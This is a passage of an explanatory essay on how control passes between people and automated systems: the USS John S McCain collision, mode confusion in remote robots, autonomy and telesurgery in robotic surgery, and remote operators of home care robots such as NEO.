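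Sailors at the stern then took over the steering, and the rudder swung 33 degrees to the left. Singapore's investigators attributed this to a steering test in the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* says the stern station's rudder setting was already 33 degrees left when it took control. If so, the sailors repeated the mistake made at Nogales by moving control to a station whose settings did not match those of the station they were taking over from.

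The tanker hit the destroyer just before 5:24, about three minutes after the helmsman's report. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The NTSB found that the destroyer's crew could have cleared the tanker's bow by changing course and speed until about 30 seconds before impact, had they understood the situation (Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*).

The Navy and the NTSB emphasised different causes. The Navy listed the crew's loss of awareness, failure to follow collision-avoidance rules, and poor knowledge of the controls. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* identifies the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The NTSB's emphasis seems better supported. The lee helmsman was on loan from a ship with a different steering system, and the qualification process did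 not require him to show that he could transfer control. The ship's written procedures didn't explain how to transfer it, and the 14 people on watch on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous day.

For about two minutes, the helmsman was responsible for steering a ship he could not steer, and the man next to him, who could, had no order to do so. This broke the engineers' rule about responsibility, authority and ability, though no one had decided to change the division of work.

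### Finding mode confusion before an accident

The type of bridge system on the McCain had operated for years without a major incident, according to an investigative article on gCaptain. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that operators understand a machine's modes.

Engineers can search for mode confusion by drawing one diagram of the machine's modes and the events that change them, and a second of how the operator thinks the modes change. A computer then runs the same events through both diagrams and looks for any sequence after which they differ. The computer scientist John Rushby used this approach, and Bredereke and Lankenau applied it to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair.

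Suppose the delivery robot has three modes. In Auto the policy drives, in Remote the operator drives, and in Hold the robot stands still. The engineers do not want it to block the lane forever if the operator's computer crashes, so after 30 seconds in Hold it returns to Auto without a sound or a message. Nobody has told the operator about this timeout.

| Robot's mode | Event | Robot's next mode | Mode the operator expects |
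|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | She presses "take over" | Remote | Remote |
| Remote | She presses "hand back" | Auto | Auto |
| Remote | She presses "pause" | Hold | Hold |
| Hold | She presses "pause" again | Remote | Remote |
| Hold | 30 seconds pass | Auto | Hold |

Each button works only in the modes listed for it, and the operator presses only buttons that she expects to work. She takes over, pauses the robot and studies a picture for 30 seconds. The robot is now in Auto, but she believes it is in Hold. When she sees it move, she presses "pause" again to get the joystick back. The button does nothing in Auto, but she believes it has put the robot in Remote. She steers, the robot does not respond, and she may well report, like the helmsman, that she has lost steering.

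The robot's three modes and the operator's three possible beliefs about its mode make nine combinations. Five can occur under these rules, and in two of them the robot is driving itself while she thinks it is in Hold or Remote. The search also shows that the shortest way to reach one of these two is to take over, pause, and wait.

The engineers can test a correction in the same way. If a message tells the operator that the robot has returned to Auto, her expected mode in the last row also becomes Auto, and only the three matching combinations remain. This assumes she notices the message. If the engineers allow for her missing it, both mismatches come back. They could also keep the robot in Hold until she ends it, but then a crashed computer would leave the robot standing in the lane.

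Engineers need a computer to run this search on real machines, because ten on-off settings give 1,024 possible states, and pairing these with an equally detailed diagram of the operator's beliefs gives more than a million combinations. Engineers also have to judge which mismatches matter. For example, an operator who thinks the robot is driving when it is standing safely at the kerb will lose some time but is unlikely to hurt anyone.

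Finding out what operators believe is harder. Engineers who based the operator's diagram on the manual would find only the mistakes that someone who understood the manual perfectly could still make. On the McCain, the helmsman believed that an override button sent control to the stern, which no correct manual would have shown. Engineers could find such beliefs by asking operators to predict what each button will do and comparing their answers with what the machine does.

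### Remedies and the evidence for them

One proposal after the Nogales crash was to block any transfer between consoles whose levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess whether this worked, because Customs and Border Protection and General Atomics had not released the design details it had asked for. A frozen console may report old lever positions, so it would be safer to compare the new console's lever with the actual state of the fuel valve on the aircraft. The block should also show the pilot which lever is wrong, since otherwise it could leave him stuck at a console that no longer works.

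Requiring confirmation from both stations before a transfer would probably have kept the McCain's steering at the helm. The NTSB recommended that, except in emergencies, ships use computer-assisted steering, which has this safeguard (NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight*). But a station that has frozen or lost its connection cannot confirm a transfer, so the system also needs an override. Operators have to practise using it, or they may misunderstand it, as the McCain's crew did.

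Spoken confirmation takes little effort, and pilots and sailors already use it, but it has to name the function being transferred. "I have control" from the lee helmsman could have meant the throttles, the steering or both. "I have the throttles, you have the steering" would have let the helmsman check the statement against his wheel. Speech alone is not enough. The McCain's crew had headsets, but Singapore's investigators thought they probably lost track anyway as the steering passed repeatedly between the bridge and the stern.

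A visible sign of who has control should also help, if people look at it and understand it. Investigators on a similar destroyer could see the propeller displays from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatched throttles for over a minute. The technical manual did not explain the indicator that showed whether the throttles were coupled. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a 2018 review, describes a model in which an interface should show an operator what the machine is doing, why, and what it is likely to do next. A sign reading "Auto" would meet only part of that standard.

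Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* reported that the Navy had decided to replace the touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones, whose position people can see and feel. That would have helped on the McCain. But the levers at Nogales were also physical, and they misled the pilot because what they controlled changed with the mode. A separate lever for the fuel valve would have addressed that problem more directly.

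All of these remedies are based on accidents, which are weaker evidence than trials. An investigation can show that a safeguard would have interrupted one chain of events. To learn how often operators miss a message, or how many seconds a confirmation adds in an emergency, engineers would have to test the safeguards with people who do not know that a transfer is about to go wrong.

### Remote operation and learned policies

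Recent crash investigations have dealt mainly with overreliance on automation, a related problem that differs from mode confusion because a driver can know which mode is active and still trust it too much. In 2026 the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise, which automates part of the driving, had contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024. Both drivers were in their cars, so the findings are weak evidence about remote operators who join in the middle of a trip.

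Companies have rarely published what a remote person's screen showed during an incident. Without that information, outsiders cannot distinguish mode confusion from a bad decision by someone who knew who had control.

The state-diagram method is still useful when the policy is learned. The software that passes control between the operator and the policy usually has a short list of modes, even if the policy is a large neural network. Engineers can treat the policy as a closed box inside Auto and check everything around it. This would catch the silent return to Auto in the robot example.

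An alert triggered by mode changes would not catch a change in behaviour within a mode. A policy may switch from waiting behind a parked van to overtaking it while the display still shows "Auto". Changes are even harder to detect under blended control, because the policy's share of control, α, can rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without any step that an operator would recognise as a change of mode. Engineers could divide α into bands and alert the operator whenever it changes band, but frequent alerts would soon become easy to ignore.

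Software updates can also make an operator's beliefs out of date. Suppose the robot used to stop whenever a cyclist came within five metres, but after retraining it slows down instead. The buttons and the name of the mode are the same. An operator with months of experience may be more likely than a new one to misjudge what the robot will do, because she has learned to count on the stop.

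## Control and responsibility in robotic surgery

In most robotic operations, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient, looks into a viewer showing the picture from a camera inside the body, and moves two hand controls. A computer tracks the controls through sensors and makes the instruments inside the patient copy their movements. Like the bridge of the McCain, the robot has modes, and the same hand movement can move an instrument in one mode and do nothing in another.

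### From the surgeon's hands to the instruments

The instruments usually move less than the hands do. At a scaling of 3 to 1, a hand movement of 6 centimetres moves the instrument 2 centimetres, and a slip of 3 millimetres becomes a slip of 1 millimetre. The software also filters out fast hand tremors.

With scaling, the surgeon has to move her hand 30 centimetres to move an instrument 10, so she runs out of room. She then presses a clutch pedal to disconnect the controls from the instruments, moves her hands back to a comfortable position and releases the pedal. Computer users do the same when they lift a mouse and put it down again in the middle of the desk.

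The clutch also makes it easier to pass control to another surgeon. An instrument follows only hand movements made since the last clutch release, so it can stay where it is when a second surgeon takes over, wherever that surgeon's hands are. The Predator's consoles at Nogales lacked this protection.

On the da Vinci, a widely used system, a sensor in the viewer detects the surgeon's head. If she looks up, the instruments lock in place, so she cannot move a blade that she isn't watching. The sensor only detects where her head is, so the instruments would stay unlocked for a tired surgeon staring into the viewer. Locking is also a weaker safeguard in surgery than stopping is for a robot on a pavement, because a cut artery keeps bleeding while the instruments are still.

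### Levels of autonomy

In 2017 Yang and colleagues proposed a scale for surgical robots that runs from level 0 (no autonomy) to level 5 (full autonomy). In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues applied a similar scale to 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older robots with newly cleared features.

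| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Draws up a plan for the patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions while a surgeon supervises | 0 |
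| 5, full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | 0 |

Automation has gone furthest in bone surgery, partly because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation. The surgeon plans the cuts on a CT scan. At the start of the operation, she touches several points on the bone with a tracked probe so the software can line up the scan with the patient. With some robots, she then does the sawing herself. The arm that holds the saw moves freely inside the planned region but resists her or cuts the power at the edge.

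Other bone robots do more of the work. Lee and colleagues rate the TMINI, a handheld tool that corrects for the surgeon's hand movements, at level 2. They rate the TSolution One, which mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches, at level 3.

In bone surgery, the surgeon normally approves the boundary as part of the plan. The weak point is the alignment of the scan with the bone. If the scan is off by 3 millimetres, the robot will hold the saw precisely to a boundary that is wrong by the same amount, and a surgeon who trusts the limit may push against it more confidently than she would push an unconstrained saw.

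Researchers disagree on how to apply the levels. *Surgery 4.0* puts autonomous bone milling at level 4, although it describes much the same arrangement, in which a surgeon approves a plan and then supervises. A level is therefore a poor guide to who should be held responsible for a bad cut. It is more useful to know what the surgeon approved and whether she could have stopped the cutting in time.

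### Operating from another city

Only signals pass between the console and the instruments, so the console can be in a different hospital. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Japan Surgical Society's rules for three arrangements. In telementoring, a remote surgeon talks to the local surgeon and draws on the local surgeon's screen. In telesurgical support, the two surgeons take turns with the robot by switching control between consoles. In full telesurgery, no surgeon is with the patient, and Japan does not currently allow this.

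Suppose a remote surgeon is removing a tumour by telesurgical support. The local surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses are with the patient, and clinical engineers at both ends look after the robot. Video and commands travel over one line, and the surgeons talk over another so they can still talk if the first fails. Under the Japanese guidelines, the link may add at most 100 milliseconds of delay, including the round trip and the time to compress and decompress the signals. The console must be able to switch control between the surgeons and must record every switch.

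If something goes wrong, the local surgeon or her staff decide whether to suspend or end the remote part of the operation. The local hospital must have the people and equipment to finish without the remote surgeon, by keyhole or open surgery if necessary. The teams write down in advance when they will stop and when they will change to another technique.

Artifon, Kfouri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system*, relied on the remote surgeon to judge when delay or picture quality had become unsafe, without a fixed numerical limit. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* describes a chest surgery programme at the same two sites in São Paulo that instead set a ceiling of 200 milliseconds, which the delay never reached. A surgeon's judgement can take into account that a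 delay matters more beside an artery than during a camera movement, but a fixed ceiling is easier to check afterwards and still applies when a surgeon absorbed in a difficult step wants to continue.

### Results with patients

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial at five Chinese hospitals, reported in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 72 patients with prostate cancer or kidney tumours to remote or local robotic surgery, and 63 had the operation. All 32 remote operations succeeded, as did 30 of the 31 local ones. An operation counted as a success only if, among other things, the team did not switch to local control. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (Tai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial, without a comparison group, that also needed no takeovers. *The Path to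 Global Equity in Surgical Care* reports operations between Asia and the Middle East.

| Study | Remote operations | Distance | Average delay | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32 | 1,000–2,800 km | 20–48 ms, by route | 0 |
| Tai and colleagues | 18 | 450–2,200 km | 38 ms | 0 |
| Artifon and colleagues | 5 | about 5 km | about 12 ms | 1 |
| *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* | 4 with a reported average | about 14,000 km | 164 ms | 0 |

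These results are encouraging, but they come from few operations. A system that needed a takeover in 9 of every 100 operations would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 32 operations without one. The surgeons in both Chinese trials had each done at least 500 robotic operations. In the randomised trial, the surgical teams judged their own success, although against criteria set beforehand.

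The operations between Asia and the Middle East would exceed the Japanese limit on delay even with better equipment. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 28,000 kilometres takes at least 140 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 5 centimetres a second travels 8 millimetres in 164 milliseconds and 2 millimetres in 40 milliseconds. Tai and colleagues cite earlier research in which surgeons did not notice delays below 200 milliseconds, which suggests that the Japanese limit is cautious.

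Equipment close to the robot caused more trouble than the long-distance network. The only failure in the randomised trial happened in the local group, when equipment crushed a cable before the patient was anaesthetised and the team postponed the operation. In São Paulo, a cable at the patient's side came loose near the end of a prostate operation, disconnecting the console while the network was still working. The bedside surgeon took over and completed the last ten minutes or so without complications.

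Backup lines appear to work well. During 16 operations on pigs, researchers switched the connection between lines 175 times, and none of the 15 abnormalities that the surgeons noticed coincided with a switch (*Construction of redundant communications to enhance safety against communication interruptions*). But a second long-distance line would not have helped in São Paulo, because the break was between the network and the robot.

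### How long a takeover lasts

Wang and colleagues describe the switch to the backup console as "rapid", and Tai and colleagues describe it as immediate, but neither trial gives a time in seconds. Neither trial needed a takeover, so there was none to time during an operation. The São Paulo report gives the length of the remaining surgery, which is different from how long nobody controlled the instruments.

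The software may switch consoles almost at once, but the local surgeon also has to notice the failure, agree with her colleague that she is taking over, get to the console and find her place in the operation. Communication problems can slow the handover. During a remote hysterectomy in Europe, the sound was poor at times and the team limited itself to essential instructions (*Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology*).

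In the pig experiments, remote surgeons took an average of 8.9 seconds to press on the bleeding after a deliberate puncture of a vein to the kidney. If the link had failed at the moment of the puncture, the bleeding would have continued until the local surgeon had taken over and found it. Hospitals could measure this delay in rehearsals by cutting the link without warning and timing how long the local surgeon takes to make the first useful movement.

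### Who answers for the remote surgeon's cut

In telesurgical support, the Japanese guidelines make the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital responsible for the outcome by default. This rule gives the patient someone to turn to, and it suits decisions about whether to continue the operation, because the local surgeon can stop the remote surgeon and finish it herself. It suits the remote surgeon's individual movements less well, because the local surgeon cannot prevent a bad cut that takes half a second.

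The local surgeon may be less experienced than the remote surgeon. The remote surgeon must be qualified to teach robotic surgery, while a board-certified local surgeon who holds the robot certificates needs to have done the planned procedure before or to have had direct instruction from a certified teacher at least once. A junior surgeon could therefore be held responsible for a mistake made by the expert helping her.

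The guidelines let the two hospitals share responsibility differently if they discuss each case and record their agreement. With the required log of control switches, they could divide it more fairly by holding whoever controlled the instruments responsible for the cut and the local surgeon responsible for letting the operation continue. Patients should also be told about the arrangement. *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* reports that a Society of Robotic Surgery consensus statement includes the surgical chain of command among the topics to review with patients before they consent.

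### SRT-H and the gallbladder

In all these remote operations, a surgeon guided the instruments. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a learned policy guide them instead for part of a gallbladder removal, using pig organs outside the body. The robot had to find the correct duct and artery, clip them and cut between the clips, in a total of 17 steps.

Every three seconds, the system's planner uses the five latest camera frames to produce an instruction for the next step, such as "grab gallbladder", a possible correction, and a flag that selects which of the two to use. A second policy turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement. The team trained both on recordings of people operating the robot. In some recordings, the operator deliberately missed a grasp or misplaced a gripper and then recovered, so the policy also learned to recover from mistakes. The project's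 web page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives a total of about 18,000 demonstrations, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, gives about 16,000.

SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, and nobody intervened to correct it. People did load clips and change tools when the robot paused, which a nurse would normally do. In a preliminary comparison, it was 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon but moved more smoothly. A robot that failed three times in ten would still complete eight in a row about 6 percent of the time, so the test shows that the method works but not how often it would fail. The organs also did not bleed or move with breathing.

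The planner correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95 percent of the time. It makes 100 decisions in five minutes, so at that accuracy about five would be wrong. The robot could still succeed because most mistakes, such as a missed grasp, leave time to try again. Clipping the wrong duct is harder to undo, and cutting it is even harder to undo.

A person can also correct the robot with spoken phrases such as "move the left gripper closer to me", but in the eight test runs the corrections came from the planner. The researchers authorised the whole sequence when they started the robot, but no person authorised the individual steps, including the cuts. The planner decided when each step was finished and what came next.

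### Live animals and step-by-step permission

In a more recent experiment, a surgeon had more control over the sequence. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a policy on recordings of a surgeon removing the appendix from live rabbits with ordinary hand-held instruments. They tested it on four other live rabbits. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and pressed a key to start each phase: approach, lift, approach for the cut, and cut. The surgeon could take back control at any moment.

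The policy finished three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over control with the robot's left arm in an awkward position, and the controller stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon completed that operation by hand, and all four rabbits survived the week of observation.

That failure happened at the handoff. Before each handoff, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments' starting position with their ranges in the training recordings. In two of the three successful operations, the surgeon went ahead with only four of the six in range. Engineers would need many more trials to say how far outside those ranges the instruments can be for a safe handoff.

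The system relied on the surgeon's keypresses because its software could not reliably identify the current phase. Its phase predictor agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 percent of the time. In an earlier simulation, the policy reached and gripped the tissue safely 81 percent of the time when given the correct phase, but only 25 percent when given a predictor's output. The surgeon's permission therefore also gave the policy information it needed, much like a remote assistant's answer to a robotaxi.

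The cutting current came on only if the policy's signal passed a threshold, the policy output the command twice in a row, the jaws were closed, someone had armed the system, and an operator's interlock allowed it. The robot was also set to stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its pivot point at the incision. Under the policy's control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. Every breach of the 5-millimetre limit that day happened while a person was steering the robot.

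In other systems, the human gives permission at a different point. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance* (2026), a learned policy moves only the camera, and the operator starts each task with a spoken instruction. The policy succeeded in all ten attempts at focusing but in only five of ten at levelling the picture. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a robot that picks up surgical sponges for counting. An operator first writes a protocol listing the permitted orders of steps. A model then chooses each step within that protocol, and visual checks have to confirm it.

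The camera policy was tested on the spoken command "stop" ten times, and it worked every time. A policy that failed to respond to one stop command in five would still pass that test about one time in nine. More importantly, the command works only if speech software transcribes the word and the policy responds correctly, so the operator depends on the same system they are trying to stop. This may be acceptable for a camera, but a robot that cuts should have a pedal or button that halts the motors without going through the policy.

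### What the harm reports show

The main study of harm from robotic surgery, *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), is now mostly of historical interest. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed reports made from 2000 to 2013 to MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* gives their totals as 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, over an estimated 1.75 million operations. From 2007 on, reports of injury or death averaged about 83 per 100,000 operations.

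Pieces of burnt or broken instruments fell into the patient in 14.7 percent of the reports, and instruments moved or switched on unintentionally in 8.6 percent. The rate of reported events in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery was 2.2 times the rate in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots more often.

The database cannot give a true rate of harm, because doctors do not have to report to it, so many events are missing, and a report does not establish that the robot caused the injury. It is also a poor source on control. A broken instrument is easy to recognise as a device problem, but if a surgeon misjudges a cut and the robot reproduces the movement exactly, the hospital may see no device problem to report.

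Newer studies are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 546 events in reports on robotic hip replacements from 2017 to 2021, of which 55.7 percent were hardware failures during surgery. Giffen, Ezzone and Ekwenna (2021), in *Robotic stapler use*, found 31 complications of at least moderate severity since 2014, but could not calculate a rate because nobody knew how often surgeons used the staplers. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to a company figure that Yee and colleagues cite. That is nearly twice the total for the 14 years the older study covered, so its rates may be a poor guide to surgery today.

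### The death of Stephen Pettitt

In February 2015, Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, had robotic surgery at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle to repair a heart valve. The operation was the first of its kind in the UK. The surgical team damaged the wall between the upper chambers of his heart and had to switch to open surgery. He died of multiple organ failure some days later.

The robot had no policy that could make decisions. The failures that emerged at the inquest were in training and supervision. The lead surgeon had never done a robotic repair of this kind, had practised on the equipment without supervision and had watched only four such operations, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Robotic surgery and the coroner*. Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot he used in operation* reported evidence that he had declined a chance to train. Robotics experts who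 were there to assist the team left partway through without telling the staff.

The experts' departure resembles a failed handoff. A surgeon attempting his first such operation may reasonably take more risks if someone who has done many is standing nearby. If the expert leaves unannounced, the surgeon goes on relying on help that is no longer there. The hospital could have required supervising experts to tell the surgeon before they left, and the team to then decide whether to continue. That would have dealt with this problem, but it would not have made up for the missing training.

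According to Harper's *Rise of the Robots*, the coroner, Karen Dilks, found that the death was a direct consequence of the operation and its complications, and said that the surgeon had been "running before he could walk". Harper also reports that conventional surgery would have carried a 1 to 2 percent risk of death. The hospital trust dismissed the surgeon (Oxford Times, *Family wants lessons to be learned after death of robotic heart surgery*). In January 2019, Dilks sent a report on the case to the Royal College of Surgeons of England (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019).

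### Surgeon, hospital and maker

Surgeons carry most of the responsibility under present rules. According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA holds that a cleared robot works only under the surgeon's direct and continuous control, so the surgeon is entirely responsible for the procedure's safety. That position is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches. Makers of such robots address this by requiring the surgeon to review and approve the plan. Lee and colleagues think this may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones.

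The hospital decides who may operate and after what training, and it provides the backup. It can require supervised practice before a surgeon begins a new kind of operation, a power that no maker or patient has. Under the Japanese guidelines, both hospitals must approve a remote surgery programme through their safety systems before it starts. After the loose cable in São Paulo, Artifon and colleagues called for hospitals to check cables and connectors as thoroughly as the network.

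The maker is responsible for describing the robot properly and for building it to work as described. Lee and colleagues found two robots whose makers had reported machine-learning features to the FDA, and three more whose makers advertised such features although the FDA's summaries did not mention them. A surgeon who does not know that a feature uses machine learning has less reason to expect it to behave oddly on an unusual patient.

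Learned policies make it harder to divide responsibility between the surgeon and the maker. Suppose the policy in the rabbit experiment had cut in the wrong place after the surgeon pressed the key for the cut. The surgeon would rightly be held responsible for handing over control and for choosing the moment. But the policy determined where the jaws closed, and the surgeon would have had only the 3 to 4.6 seconds that the current was on to notice the mistake and stop the robot.

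If the surgeon also had to answer for the position of the cut, they would be responsible for more than they could control. The maker could correct this by having the robot close its jaws, show the surgeon where it is about to cut, and wait for a second keypress before turning on the current. The operation would take a few seconds longer, but the surgeon would have approved the position of the cut.

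## Care and home robots with remote operators

A handoff in a home depends on whether the resident wants the next party to take over, as well as on that party's competence, which is the main consideration on the road and in surgery. Unlike a patient under anaesthetic, someone who lives with a care robot is awake and may have preferences about how it does household tasks. She may want to steer the robot herself or have the remote operator disconnect, but paralysis, a stroke or dementia may leave her unable to do either.

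### Who can see, command and stop

Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a humanoid robot that does housework. Her daughter, who lives elsewhere, bought the robot and has the app that controls it. A remote operator can steer the robot by appointment. Many of the rules in this hypothetical household follow those that the robot maker 1X has announced for its humanoid home robot, NEO.

| Party | What they can see | What they can command | What they can stop |
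|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | The room and the robot, but not the operator's screen | Simple tasks, by voice | The robot, if it hears and understands her |
| Remote operator | What the robot's cameras show, minus anything blurred | The robot's body, during a session | Her own movements of the robot |
| Policy | The camera pictures | The robot's body, outside sessions | Movements that break a programmed limit |
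| Daughter | The app and the list of sessions | Chores, session times, forbidden rooms | Any session, if she is looking at her phone |
| Maker | Recordings that the household shares | The software in every robot | The whole service |

The mother is the only person in the room, but she has the least dependable way to stop the robot. Voice commands are little use to her after a stroke that affects her speech, and she can't reach a button on the robot's back from a chair. Stopping the robot can also hurt her. If she is holding its arm to stand up, it needs to keep supporting her until she has sat down again.

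### How an operator enters through NEO

In *NEO Home Robot* (2025), Jang, Sleeper and Børnich offered NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, as a housekeeper and conversation partner. They promised that it would open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore it does not know, the owner books a "1X Expert" to guide it.

The owner chooses the chore and the time in the app. The operator then connects and does the job with the robot's hands. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that the operator wears a virtual-reality headset. A glowing ring on the robot's head shows that a session is under way (*Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра, 2026). The operator can also hear through the robot (BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually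 Be A Human Stranger*).

A robotaxi's software requests help when the car gets stuck, whereas NEO's owner decides when a remote operator may connect. This keeps operators from connecting unexpectedly, but if the robot gets stuck outside the approved times, it presumably has to wait until the owner arranges a session.

Owners can also declare rooms off limits. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes these as places where the robot will never go, while Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as places it may not enter under remote control. If the mother fell in an off-limits bathroom, the robot would stay outside under the first rule. Under the second, the autonomous policy could take the robot in, but the operator, who is better able to judge whether she is hurt, could not.

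*Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming" in early November 2026, although 1X's chief executive had promised that robots would reach homes that year. Some employees were already using detached NEO heads to control their televisions and other devices. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a deposit gives a customer only a place on a waiting list.

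### Cleaning by the hour

The start-up Tau Robotics already sends humanoid cleaners to homes in San Francisco. It charges $30 an hour (Song, 2026, *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). A person steers the robot as it vacuums, wipes down the kitchen, takes out the rubbish and picks up clutter. Residents cannot switch off the filming during a visit (Antipov, 2026, *Самый дешевый андроид-уборщик в мире. Стартап моет квартиры ради тренировки моделей*).

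A cleaning visit has a clear start and end, so the customer has a better idea than someone who lives with a robot of when somebody is watching. The customer also has fewer options, since anyone who objects to the filming has to do without the cleaning. Such services are still rare. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that start-ups were beginning to test humanoids in homes and that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

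### When the resident is the operator

The person receiving care may steer an assistive robot arm themselves. Suppose a man with paralysed arms and legs uses a chin joystick to make the arm bring a cup to his mouth. The policy steadies the cup, and a remote technician can take over if the arm gets stuck. The technician may be quicker, but only the man can feel whether the rim is pressing on his lip.

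Roboticists say a design has *variable autonomy* if the robot's share of the work changes during operation. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, a review by Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), distinguishes designs in which the human, the system, or either of them may start a change. In the third kind, called mixed initiative, the more capable party may seize control or be given it. The review cites a simulation experiment in which mixed initiative led to better performance on navigation tasks than letting only the human start a change.

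That rule suits a rescue robot in a collapsed building. In his kitchen, the man would keep losing control of the cup, because the software or the technician would usually score higher on speed and spillage. A better rule for him would let them offer help but impose it only to stop the arm from injuring him. Even an able-bodied participant in the feeding-robot trial, who could have reached for the plate, objected when the robot didn't follow the choice of food.

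### What the tests have covered

There is little evidence about how such handoffs work for the people receiving care. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers published between 2010 and 2021. Most of the studies used simulations or artificial settings, and most participants were university students or members of the research team. The studies examined only the operator's role, and no participant acted as the person receiving care.

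Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, which loaded forks into a dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and fetched water from the fridge. According to Компьютерра, a remote operator did all of this. With the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork*, the robot failed to pick something up off the floor and lost its balance, and a person again had to finish the tasks. These demonstrations are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the policy may have improved since.

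1X was open about the operators' role. The Jerusalem Post reported that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said people would do most of the work at first. Notebookcheck noted that the company had not specified which functions would work without a person at launch.

Even a precise figure for autonomy could mislead buyers. Suppose that a policy completes 95 percent of steps without help, that a load of laundry takes 20 steps, and that failures are independent. The chance that it finishes the whole load alone is:

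0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A person would have to step in on nearly two loads out of three. If the robot completed each step successfully 99 percent of the time, a person would still be needed for about one load in five, and at 99.9 percent, for one in 50. Makers should therefore report the share of whole chores their robots finish without a person, since this determines how often a household has to let somebody in.

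There is more evidence about robots that work beside a therapist. Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, describes trials of QT, a child-sized robot for autism therapy, at several sites. After several sessions, children made more eye contact and took turns more with their human therapists. But the therapist writes each scenario, stays in the room and ends the session with practice between people, so we can learn little from these trials about a robot whose only human helper is in another city.

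Incidents involving robots that remote workers steer in people's homes are largely undocumented. There seems to be no public series comparable to NHTSA's reports on robotaxi crashes or the FDA's database of surgical malfunctions, incomplete as that database is. A broken glass, a missed dose or a frightened resident may be recorded only in the company's own files, if at all.

### Today's correction in tomorrow's policy

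A remote session in the home also produces training data for the policy. The system records the camera images and how the operator moved the robot. Engineers then train the policy to respond to similar images with similar movements, and send the new version to the robots. Workers also make such recordings away from customers' homes. One worker can spend eight hours a day using a robot to pour the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

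Recordings made when the policy has failed are especially useful because they cover the situations it handles badly. They can also give a few operators a large influence on the policy. Suppose a company has 10,000 recorded sessions and a pill box appears in only 20 of them. In 15 of those, the operator put the box on a high shelf because small children lived in the house. Those 15 sessions are 0.15 percent of the data but three-quarters of the examples with a pill box. After the next update, the policy may put the 82-year-old woman's pills where she cannot reach them.

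A log from her home would show that the policy was in control and that no operator had connected for days, but not that operators in other homes had taught the policy this habit. To learn that, an investigator would need to know which recordings the engineers used to train that version. The engineers could then retrain the policy without the 15 sessions and see whether it still chose the high shelf. Even this test might be inconclusive, because training involves randomness and two runs on the same data can produce different policies.

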